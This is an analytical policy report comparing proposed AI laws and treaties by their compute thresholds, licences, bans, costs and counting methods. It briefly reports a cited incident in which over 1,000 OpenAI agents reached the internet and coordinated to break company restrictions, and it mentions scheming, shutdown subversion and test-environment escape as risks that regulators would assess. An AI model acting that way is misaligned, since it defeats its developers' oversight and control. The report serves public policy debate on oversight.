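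### What the Sanders–Casar bill bans

Sanders and Casar's bill, H.R. 10538, combines a licence and a ban much as ControlAI's briefs do. It would permanently ban superintelligence, however little compute was used to train it. It would license "advanced" AI, but only after a pause on developing it.

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill has two definitions of superintelligence, neither of which contains a number. One covers AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work. The other covers AI that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then do so. This second definition is close to the one in MIRI's draft agreement.

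The first definition seems to have become narrower while the sponsors worked on the bill. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording might have banned a model that was only as good as a professional at law, programming and medicine. The later wording would ban it only if it were better than people at most things, and a regulator would still have to decide which things to count.

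Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with what Casar calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". It says these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the new department to watch for.

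A literal ban on the capacity to deceive could cover much of the industry, because many models already on sale can write a convincing lie. The early summary suggests a milder approach, in which the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and would order destruction only for superintelligence.

### Who decides what counts as "advanced"

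The bill uses a compute threshold for the pause and the licence. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, instead describes a rolling threshold and says the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have total authority over the definition. The two accounts are compatible if 10^25 is the starting value and the department's head can change it later.

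That would give one official a lot of power. A secretary could respond to a new training method within weeks, while a treaty conference might take years. But a secretary who opposed the law could raise the threshold above every existing model, so that none of them would need a license.

At the starting value, the pause would reach well beyond the largest companies. A 10^25 run costs about $7 million, based on Heim and Koessler's price, and Epoch AI had counted 33 models above that level by mid-2025. The pause could also affect people who adapt existing models. If fine-tuning counts as development, even a small adjustment to Llama 3.1 405B might have to wait until the pause ended.

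The pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. AI companies would therefore have a strong reason to want the department working quickly. But a president or a Senate could prolong the pause, even unintentionally, by leaving the department without a secretary.

### Getting permission after the pause

Once the rules were in place, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit plans before developing each system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A company with a charter could therefore still be unable to sell a model it had finished.

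According to Wilkins, the department would have complete access to a company's digital and physical infrastructure, including its data centres. This is more access than ControlAI asks for in its briefs and is closer to the inspections MIRI proposes, although the inspectors would all work for the government of the developer's own country.

The reports don't describe a standard that a model must meet. The department would write the safety rules after the bill passed, with advice from a board of experts, so Congress would be voting for a licensing system without knowing how hard a licence would be to get. ControlAI and Aguirre do state the kind of evidence they want, even if nobody can yet produce it.

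Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Wilkins, employees could also be barred from working in the industry for 10 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution.

### The argument over the Sanders–Casar bill

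The sponsors base much of their case on the companies' own statements and failures. A 3 September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites a July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The release also quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and accuses all three of doing nothing meaningful to keep them.

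The July incident is good evidence that a leading developer can lose track of its systems, but weaker evidence for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The failure was in how OpenAI contained and monitored its agents, and a company could make the same mistake with a model trained on less compute.

Some people in the industry support the bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and says "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who was not speaking for the company, expects the current path to end in an existential catastrophe.

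Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, objects to the bill because more capable AI systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for American families. He calls banning them "a profound mistake" in a statement from ITIF (2026). Casar responds that the bill would not pause all AI and that he also hopes for medical breakthroughs.

Casar is right that specialised models below the threshold could continue. But much of what Castro hopes for would come from general-purpose models above it, which the bill would stop. The losses from the pause would depend mainly on how long it lasted, which the bill leaves open.

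Others, including people in the technology industry, object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against leaving safety to the companies, but it doesn't address the worry that China would carry on.

To address that worry, the bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and its sponsors also want to use export controls. Aguirre's plan does more to reassure people who fear falling behind, because the United States could lift its pause if other countries refused to take similar steps. The Sanders–Casar bill's pause depends only on what happens in Washington, and its ban on superintelligence is permanent.

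Some people who fear superintelligence do not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between President Trump and President Xi. Trump has told the UN that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and has rejected what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

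### Tests before sale

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would postpone deciding on licences and bans until the government knew more. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had earlier proposed a tiered licensing system, introduced it in September 2025. Like the Sanders–Casar bill, it covers "advanced" systems, but Congress Docket gives its threshold as more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders–Casar figure, so the word refers to quite different groups of models in the two bills.

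The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. This would protect developers from a sudden change by one official, but it would also make the threshold slow to update.

Developers of covered systems would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which already runs the national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the programme would include:

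- standardised and classified evaluations
- attacks on the model's safeguards at least as strong as those that people use in the real world
- assessments by third parties
- blind evaluations
- formal reports to the developers on the results.

The testers would assess the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". The bill defines these to include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which an AI system secretly works towards aims of its own. Failed attempts also count, so a model that tried and failed to escape from a test environment would provide relevant evidence.

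Anyone who deployed a covered system commercially without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. At Heim and Koessler's price, the total minimum fine would exceed the computing cost of a 10^26 run after ten weeks. A company earning much more than $1 million a day from its model might still profit by paying the fine, unless a court set it well above the minimum.

This requirement is weaker than a licence. A developer must take part in the tests before selling a model, but the reported terms don't require the model to pass them. The bill also doesn't require consent before training starts, so a developer could build a model above 10^26 FLOP and perhaps use it internally before the department tested it.

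The Hawley-Blumenthal bill could lead to stronger measures later. The text on Congress.wiki gives the Energy Secretary 360 days after enactment to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results. The programme would also develop options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. Sanders and Casar would impose a ban first and let experts write the rules afterwards, while Hawley and Blumenthal want to collect evidence before choosing the rules.

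Waiting for evidence makes it easier to choose a sensible threshold, but 360 days is a long time in AI development. If a developer trained an uncontrollable model during that period, the tests would come too late. The bill would be most useful if dangerous abilities appeared gradually enough for testers to notice them.

The testing programme has Republican support beyond Hawley. A December 2025 summary from Sen. Blackburn's office includes an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program" in the Department of Energy as one section of a much broader proposal, which also has rules on children's use of chatbots.

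### An earlier attempt in the Senate

In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act (S. 5616), which would have set thresholds for both models and data centres and created an AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. According to its text on GovInfo, the government should address extreme risks while helping American companies stay ahead of foreign adversaries, and should avoid rules that would keep new companies out of the market.

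In a framework published that April, Romney and three of the other sponsors had suggested an initial threshold of 10^26 operations. It would have applied to general-purpose models and to those meant for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. Developers would have needed a licence before release, with terms that depended on the model's risk. Safer models could have been available to everyone, and riskier ones only to vetted customers.

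Its sponsors introduced the bill two weeks before that Congress ended, so it lapsed almost immediately. But it shows that a licence based on compute once had supporters in both parties, who saw it as compatible with winning a technological race.

### Anthropic's draft

A low threshold does not necessarily make a bill strict. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had circulated to members of Congress. Its duties for large developers would begin at 10^25 FLOP and include periodic evaluations by outside organisations. The Sanders–Casar bill would trigger a pause at the same threshold.

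Under the draft bill described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and periodically assess a company and its most advanced models. The company could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

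The evaluators would not need a licence, so the government could not turn away incompetent ones in advance. The rule on payment would stop a company from buying a particular result, but the company could still choose an evaluator known for leniency. The deadline is counted from the end of the assessment, so evaluators who noticed something alarming in the first week of a two-month assessment could wait until the end to report it.

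The government would have to convince a court before it could block a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) describes the test as a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

California's SB 53 uses similar figures to describe the catastrophes that companies must plan for. Anthropic's draft would use them as a condition for government action, and the word "imminent" makes that condition very hard to meet. A model might make it much easier to design a biological weapon even when no particular attack is close. By the time the government could show that an attack was imminent, an order against the model might come too late to help.

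The test also applies to release or use. It would not give the government a general power to stop a training run, so the draft has neither a training licence nor a compute cap.

### The rival bill and the backlash

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that was already before Congress. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls Anthropic's draft much weaker and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Hashim also fears that passing a weak law now would prevent a stronger one later.

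The comparison with today makes sense given the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. The draft would require a court hearing and a written test, which would make another such intervention considerably harder. This is an advantage for anyone worried about arbitrary government power, and it is also plainly in Anthropic's commercial interest.

The FRONTIER Act's licensing provisions seem to concern evaluators more than developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, describes an earlier draft by the same sponsors. That draft defines a role for "independent verification organizations" and separate categories for frontier developers and large frontier developers. If the government licenses such organisations, it can refuse or remove a bad one, which registration alone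 would not allow. This is a real difference from Anthropic's draft, but licensing auditors falls far short of requiring developers to get permission before training.

Anthropic defended the draft, saying it turned proposals the company had been making publicly since June into legislative text. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted in law. Some ideas, including those in chief executive Dario Amodei's essay on pacing AI development, were too new to have become policy language.

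In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger who reviewed the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, accepts that a company's draft need not be its ideal law. But Mowshowitz objects that lawmakers treat such a draft as what the company is asking for, and that it can become the starting point for negotiations. On that view, leaving out stronger measures makes Congress less likely to add them.

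The draft would also override some state laws on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic found this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. More precise wording on state law would address one complaint but would not change the test for blocking a model.

### A ban in Britain

The British MP Alex Sobel has proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, with support from ControlAI. Like the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill, it targets what a system can do. Pinsent Masons quotes a speech in its favour that presents the ban as a matter of national sovereignty and describes superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to seize control of critical infrastructure.

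The argument is strongest for systems built in Britain. A British law could not stop an American or Chinese company from building superintelligence in its own country, and a system able to threaten humanity would threaten Britain wherever it was. ControlAI is trying to address this by working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. Until several of those bans pass, the British bill would do more to set an example than to prevent superintelligence.

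The government has refused to back the bill. Without government support, a bill from an individual MP rarely gets enough parliamentary time to become law.

### Prospects in December 2026

| Proposal | What sets the line | Strongest measure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10538 (Sanders–Casar) | 10^25 for the pause and licence, which a secretary could change; abilities for the ban | Permanent ban | Pending in Congress |
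| S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | 10^26, unless Congress approves a change | No commercial deployment without taking part in tests | Pending; no floor debate by June 2026 |
| S. 5616 (Romney and others) | 10^26 in the sponsors' earlier framework | Licence before release, in the same framework | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Anthropic's draft | 10^25 for large developers; imminent harm for blocking a model | Court order against release or use | Anthropic has promised to revise it |
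| Sobel bill | Abilities | Ban on developing superintelligence | No government backing |

Unless the American bills pass first, they will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce them, and the Democrats' victory in the November midterms has improved the prospects of the Sanders–Casar bill. Wilkins reports that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is also promoting it, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda on the first day of the new Congress. More moderate Democrats have not yet committed. Even if they did, Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

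## How wide are the gaps between the tiers, and how were the numbers chosen?

In two of the plans, the ban begins at 100 times the compute of the lowest tier. Scher and colleagues at MIRI require approval above 10^22 FLOP and ban training above 10^24, while *Keep the Future Human* requires registration above 10^25 and bans training above 10^27. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024), an earlier version of that essay, at one point put the ban at only ten times the registration level.

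The treaty Miotti drafted in 2023 has the widest gap, a factor of 1,000. The table also includes two existing laws with more than one level.

| Plan or law | Lower level (FLOP) | Upper level (FLOP) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^21, safeguards | 10^24, ban | 1,000 |
| Scher and colleagues, new models | 10^22, approval | 10^24, ban | 100 |
| Scher and colleagues, further training of old models | 10^22, approval | 10^23, ban | 10 |
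| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^25, registration | 10^27, ban | 100 |
| EU AI Act and guidelines | 10^23, basic duties | 10^25, systemic-risk duties | 100 |
| US Treasury rule on investment in China | 10^23, notification | 10^25, ban on the deal | 100 |
| ControlAI, 2025 | 10^25, licence | No number | None to measure |
| Frontier and Horizon proposal, 2023 | No number | No number | None to measure |

ControlAI's bans depend on what a system can do, so a company with a training licence can't calculate how much room it has left.

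Every number in the table is a whole power of ten, so a gap can only be a factor of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. MIRI gives reasons for each of its levels but none for the ratio between them, so its 100-fold gap looks like a by-product of choosing each level separately.

### A factor of 100 in money, chips and time

MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about a million dollars. The cost estimates in the draft agreement use the cloud company CoreWeave's October 2025 rental prices for Nvidia B200 chips, and assume 8-bit training at 50% utilisation.

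The table below extends that figure to other sizes of run, assuming that cost rises in proportion to compute. The chip figures are based on H100s running at 8-bit precision and the same 50% utilisation, or about 990 trillion operations per second each.

| Training compute | Rental cost | H100s needed to finish in 30 days | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | $1,000 | 1 | 17 minutes |
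| 10^22 FLOP | $10,000 | 4 | 3 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP | $100,000 | 39 | 28 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1 million | 390 | 12 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | $10 million | 3,900 | 4 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | 39,000 | 3 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | $1 billion | 390,000 | 32 years |

MIRI's approval tier covers projects ranging from those a university group could pay for out of a small grant to those costing $1 million. Aguirre's registration tier covers projects costing from $10 million to $1 billion. To reach Aguirre's cap in a month, a developer would need 390,000 H100s, about a third of Colossus 2's capacity.

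Developers who buy their chips pay more up front. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, the 390 chips needed for a month-long run at MIRI's cap would cost about $12 million, and the 390,000 chips needed for a run at Aguirre's cap would cost about $12 billion.

The assumption of proportional cost is reasonable but hard to check. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, associated the European threshold with runs of about $10 million and the American one with runs of about $100 million, which matches the table. Heim and Koessler's figures of $7 million and $70 million also differ by a factor of ten, but that ratio follows from their method, which multiplied a fixed price per operation by the number of operations. In practice, very large runs need more expensive networking and lose more time to chip failures, though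 very large customers can negotiate discounts. The table is precise enough to distinguish a $10,000 project from a $1 million one, but not to set a budget.

### Why MIRI chose 10^22 and 10^24

Experts disagree about how to choose such numbers and whether to use them at all. In the second half of 2024, the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements. They generally agreed that several groups should have a say in setting thresholds, and that different types of threshold should serve different purposes. They were divided on the role of training compute, how to set the levels, and how many there should be.

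MIRI wants people to have the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially increase the risk of catastrophe. But nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or even an AI that could do AI research on its own.

Scaling laws are a limited guide to where the thresholds should go, because they predict a model's loss rather than its abilities. A company can train several small models, plot their loss against compute, and extend the curve to predict the loss of a larger one. To judge whether the larger model could design a virus, somebody then has to connect loss to abilities, for instance through benchmark scores, which are often a poor guide to what a model can do in the real world. The curves also assume fixed algorithms and data quality, and both are improving fast.

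MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible during a halt, if the restrictions on research have stopped this improvement. If so, negotiators could pick a much better number a few years into the agreement than when they signed it, which is a good argument for making the first number easy to change.

MIRI puts its ban below the largest existing models partly because those models already seem close to some dangerous abilities. By 2025 AI companies were saying they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI had announced that it planned to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIRI is especially worried about an AI that could do research because, once many people had one, inspectors would find it much harder to enforce the limits on research. This reason has become stronger since MIRI published it, now that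 AI models write most of Anthropic's code.

MIRI also allowed for the one to two years it expected between the proposal and the start of the agreement. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP on the first day of the agreement would match a run of between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP with 2025 methods. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10^24. So a cap set below the compute used for either model might still allow new models just as capable by the time it applied.

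Negotiators with different fears might choose different caps. Someone worried mainly about unemployment might want a cap low enough to stop anyone from ever training a better model than today's, since even small improvements could eliminate jobs. MIRI is trying to prevent superintelligence, and it hopes that the dangerous level is well above today's models. It still recommends staying below today's models because it doesn't know how far above them the dangerous level is.

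MIRI calls the result a gamble, and it combines two bets. The first is that nobody could build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms and data that existed before the agreement. The second is that nobody could build it with 10^22 FLOP, a scale inspectors would not monitor, even with the help of illegal research.

### Objections to MIRI's numbers

A reader of MIRI's post thought 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours of work for a single H100, might be enough to build superintelligence. No government could police that, so the reader wanted to build the plan around what inspectors can enforce. MIRI considered this approach but gave it little weight. Enforcement alone would favour a higher cap, since larger runs are easier to notice.

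The reader's figure is far below anything MIRI considers likely, but the argument shows when the choice of a number matters. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is better than one of 10^25 only if superintelligence takes an amount of compute between the two. If it takes less, neither cap prevents it. If it takes more, both do, and the lower cap rules out useful models without adding any protection. MIRI can't say how likely it is that the true figure is in that range, and its case depends on the view that setting the cap too high would do much more harm than setting it too low.

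Another reader pointed out that MIRI's ban starts far below the thresholds in European and Californian law. Politicians may refuse to ban models that existing law doesn't treat as advanced. The same reader suspected that legislators had chosen those higher thresholds for political feasibility rather than safety. One of the post's writers agreed and said that the post concentrated on the safety analysis. A government that accepted the analysis would still have to explain to voters why its own laws set much higher thresholds.

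### The lower level and the sixteen chips

MIRI chose 10^22 FLOP for more practical reasons. Models of that size have so far appeared harmless, and MIRI didn't want ordinary users to break the rules by accident. *Close the Gates* gives the speed of the RTX 4090, a top-end gaming graphics card, as about 330 trillion operations per second. One card would need nearly a year of running nonstop at full speed to reach 10^22 FLOP. MIRI is right that nobody would do this by mistake, but anyone with $10,000 can rent the same amount of computing, so the threshold would still affect students and small start-ups who reach it on purpose.

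Scher and colleagues also chose the limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters to fit the two training levels. The calculation is short. An H100 does about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second in 8 bits, and half of that is 9.9 × 10^14. Sixteen of them together do 1.58 × 10^16, so:

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

An owner of 16 unmonitored chips could reach the approval level in about a week. Reaching the ban level would take two years, which MIRI says would be longer than any previous training run and might attract attention. Training in 16-bit precision would take at least twice as long.

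The two-year figure is reassuring only if the owner has one cluster. Someone who hid ten clusters of 16 chips in different buildings and got them to work together efficiently could reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten weeks, with $5 million of hardware. The draft would treat the ten as a single cluster because they were working on the same job, so the operation would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to find it.

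Scher and colleagues acknowledge that finding small clusters is the weak point of the scheme. They think authorities could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. They chose a limit of 16 chips partly because lower limits are increasingly less feasible, although they suggest the limit might eventually have to fall to eight. MIRI's post says that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

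MIRI's two main levels, 10^22 and 10^24, are the same as in the earlier draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### How Aguirre's cap moved

Aguirre's cap has risen over time. His essay first came out in November 2023, and the version dated 17 September 2024 gives the cap only as N yottaFLOP, where a yottaFLOP is 10^24 FLOP. Companies would register any run above a hundredth of N. The most important number in this version is 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 and similar models took about that much compute to train and could match typical people at many intellectual tasks, so Aguirre suggested that it might mark the boundary between human-level and superhuman ability. In a footnote on how the plan would affect gamers, he also uses a cutoff of 10^25 FLOP.

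Another version, from before March 2025, sets the cap at 10^26 FLOP and the registration level at 10^25. *Keep the Future Human*, published that month, raised the cap to 10^27 and kept the registration level at 10^25, so the gap grew from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100.

The limit on running speed rose much further. Aguirre had estimated that a model like GPT-4 needed between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person. The version with the 10^26 cap set the speed limit at the top of that range, 10^16 FLOP/s, or about ten H100s. The 2025 essay sets it at 10^20 FLOP/s, 10,000 times higher. Unlike the earlier limit, this one would not keep the most powerful models near human speed.

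Aguirre briefly explains in a footnote that 10^27 was more compute than any AI system had used at the time, and that a higher or lower number might be justified once people better understand how ability grows with compute. This explains why the cap is not lower but doesn't show that training just below it would be safe. A cap of 10^26 would also have been awkward by then, because Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was probably already above it.

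If the cap has to stay above the largest existing model, the industry is effectively choosing the number. A better explanation for the increase is that the cap now has a narrower purpose. In 2024 Aguirre wanted it to prevent superhuman general-purpose AI, as the first and most basic step. The 2025 essay relies mainly on liability and safety standards for that and keeps the cap as a backstop against superintelligence. A backstop can reasonably be set higher than a main defence, but 10^27 is still a guess about where superintelligence begins, and Aguirre has no more evidence for it than MIRI has for 10^24.

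The 2025 numbers are consistent with each other. Aguirre would require regular permission for clusters faster than 10^18 FLOP/s, and notes that a cluster of that speed would take several months (just under four at full speed) to reach the registration level of 10^25 FLOP. A machine at the speed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would take the same time to reach the training cap of 10^27 FLOP. A cluster just small enough to avoid the permission rule would need about 32 years to reach that cap, compared with two years for an unmonitored cluster to reach MIRI's ban. Aguirre can ignore much larger clusters than MIRI can, but only because his cap is so much higher.

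### What a wide gap does

A wide gap is meant to give the authorities warning before anyone reaches the ban, but its width makes little difference within a single training run. A run heading for the ban passes the lower threshold after 1% of its computation if the gap is a factor of 100, and after 10% if it is a factor of ten, so most of the run is still to come in either case.

The hardware matters more. A run on 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days to get from MIRI's lower threshold to its ban threshold. On Colossus 2 it would take less than 40 minutes, too little time for any inspector to react, so MIRI requires a report and an approval before the run starts.

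A wide gap helps more when a developer approaches the ban threshold through a series of increasingly large models. *Close the Gates* notes that the compute used in the largest training run had grown 100-million-fold in ten years. At that pace, the leading developers would take two and a half years to cross a gap of 100, but only 15 months to cross a gap of ten. A regulator could use the extra time to examine several models and see where their abilities were heading. Progress in algorithms would reduce this margin, and a company that already owned enough chips could skip the intermediate models.

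MIRI's draft provides for evaluations of models in its middle tier, those trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, partly so that the technical body can notice if algorithms are improving despite the restrictions. If the tier began at 10^23, the technical body would have fewer models to compare and might miss a new method that someone had tried only on a small model.

The drawback of a wide gap is that very different models fall under the same duty. *Close the Gates* suggests that a tenfold difference in training compute could be like the difference between a 3-year-old and a 30-year-old. The comparison is loose, but if it's even roughly right, a hundredfold gap covers two differences of that size and a thousandfold gap covers three.

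A hundredfold gap is much more of a problem in MIRI's draft than in Aguirre's plan, because the duties are heavier. Aguirre's registry requires the details of a run, which a company spending $10 million can supply about as easily as one spending $900 million. MIRI's procedure requires inspectors from two countries and a review of all the code and data, whether the run costs $10,000 or $900,000. One solution would be to split MIRI's tier, so that developers only had to report runs from 10^22 FLOP and inspections began at 10^23, where a run costs about $100,000.

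MIRI's rule for old models leaves only a narrow gap between the threshold for approval and the ban. The approval tier covers runs that cost from $10,000 to $100,000, which are similar enough for one procedure to suit them all. But a developer who needs inspectors at 10^22 FLOP is already close to the ban, so a modest change of plan could make an approved project illegal.

### How large are the errors in counting?

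A wide gap also protects people who miscount. The size of the error depends mostly on who is counting and what they know:

- A developer who knows the model's size and its data can get very close. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula came out only about 6% below the fuller calculation by Erben and colleagues.
- The European Commission accepts estimates that are within 30% of the true figure.
- An outsider who knows the number of chips and the length of the run still has to guess the utilisation. If the outsider assumes 40% and the truth is anywhere from 20% to 60%, the estimate could be up to twice the real total.
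- An outsider who has only benchmark scores does worst. Epoch AI's estimates of this kind were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

With a gap of 100, a developer could start a run that seemed too small to need approval and end up above MIRI's ban only by underestimating its compute a hundredfold, and no honest mistake of these kinds is close to that large. Anyone near the ban should already be dealing with inspectors, who can check the count. A gap of ten leaves less room for error. An outsider who used benchmark scores to estimate that an old model's further training took 6 × 10^22 FLOP couldn't be confident that it was below the 10^23 limit.

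A wide gap between tiers doesn't help a developer planning a training run close to a threshold. If the developer's compute estimates may be 30% too low, it would have to plan for no more than 7 × 10^23 FLOP, 30% below MIRI's cap, to be sure of staying under it.

Disagreement about what to count can cause far larger discrepancies than bad arithmetic. Suppose a company uses 10^23 FLOP to train a small model on the output of a large one that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Aguirre would add the large model's training to the small model's total, making it about 2,000 times the compute used to train the small model directly. That ratio is larger than the widest gap between tiers in any of the plans. The EU would leave out the large model's training and add only the compute used to generate the data.

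Trial runs cause a similar problem. MIRI's definition of a training run includes large-scale searches for the best settings, if they adjust a model's parameters. A developer might train 50 trial versions of a model at 4 × 10^22 FLOP each and keep the best. If the search counts as one run, it totals 2 × 10^24 FLOP and is illegal. Aguirre would count only the 4 × 10^22 FLOP used for the version the developer kept, provided a person had chosen it.

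MIRI concedes that how to count FLOP is still ambiguous and that the definitions need more work. Aguirre expects little ambiguity once good rules exist, and proposes in the 2025 essay that a standards body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology write them. Companies would begin with documented good-faith estimates every quarter, and later attach a cryptographically verified total to every output of a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has already published guidelines for counting, but Aguirre considers them less precise than the essay's rules and says they leave out more of the compute.

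## Do the tiers of different plans line up?

The tiers don't line up. MIRI's draft agreement bans some training runs that are too small to need a training licence from ControlAI's regulator or to reach the compute threshold of Aguirre's registry. For example, a $5 million run could be illegal under MIRI's draft but fall below both of the other thresholds.

### Four training runs

A hypothetical company with annual revenue above $500 million trains four new general-purpose language models from scratch and sells them in Europe and California. None of the models has an ability that ControlAI would ban. At MIRI's figure of about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, the four runs would cost roughly $50,000, $5 million, $50 million and $2 billion.

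| Plan or law | 5 × 10^22 FLOP | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Approval by US and Chinese inspectors | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Miotti treaty draft, 2023 | Safeguards such as outside audits | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| ControlAI briefs, 2025 | No training licence | No training licence | Training licence | Training licence |
| Aguirre, 2025 | No registration on compute grounds | No registration on compute grounds | Registration | Ban |
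| EU AI Act | Normally nothing | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary | Also notification, evaluations and incident reports | Same as for 5 × 10^25 |
| California SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Safety and transparency duties |

New York's RAISE Act, as signed, takes effect in January 2027 and would add duties only for the largest run. The Treasury rule on investment in China applies to investors, so it isn't in the table. If the company were Chinese, American investors would have to report certain deals involving the $5 million model and could not make such deals involving the two larger ones.

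The Trump administration's voluntary framework for frontier developers doesn't fit in the table either. The administration has not published it, but the Center for American Progress says it covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The $2 billion model would count only if it performed that well, and the company could still decline to take part.

ControlAI's row is based on its briefs for lawmakers, which have no compute cap. Its longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, bans training above 10^27 FLOP and requires a licence above 10^25, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. Under those limits, the largest run would be illegal, and ControlAI and Aguirre would have the same two training thresholds. They would still treat the $50 million run differently, because ControlAI's regulator could refuse a licence, while registration with Aguirre's agency doesn't require the agency's consent.

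### Between 10^24 and 10^25

The mismatch is clearest for the $5 million run, which is about the size of the training run that produced OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. It is five times MIRI's cap but half the size at which ControlAI's training licence and Aguirre's compute registry begin.

Very roughly 20 to 70 existing models were in this range by mid-2025, judging by the counts from Scher and colleagues and Epoch AI.

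Aguirre's plan might still cover the $5 million run because of the model's abilities. Keep the Future Human would require registration, at any size, for a system that is strong in two of the essay's three properties. The essay counts MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself several kinds of game, as both general and intelligent, so it would have to be registered. A good modern language model probably would too, and one that also worked well as an agent would need an approved safety plan before training.

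ControlAI's regulator might learn about the run through the hardware. At 40% utilisation, the largest cluster that doesn't need a compute licence would take about four years to finish the run, so the company would almost certainly use a licensed data centre. If it rented the chips, the provider would have to know who it was. Aguirre's hardware rule is looser, because the largest cluster that doesn't need remote permission could finish the run in under five months.

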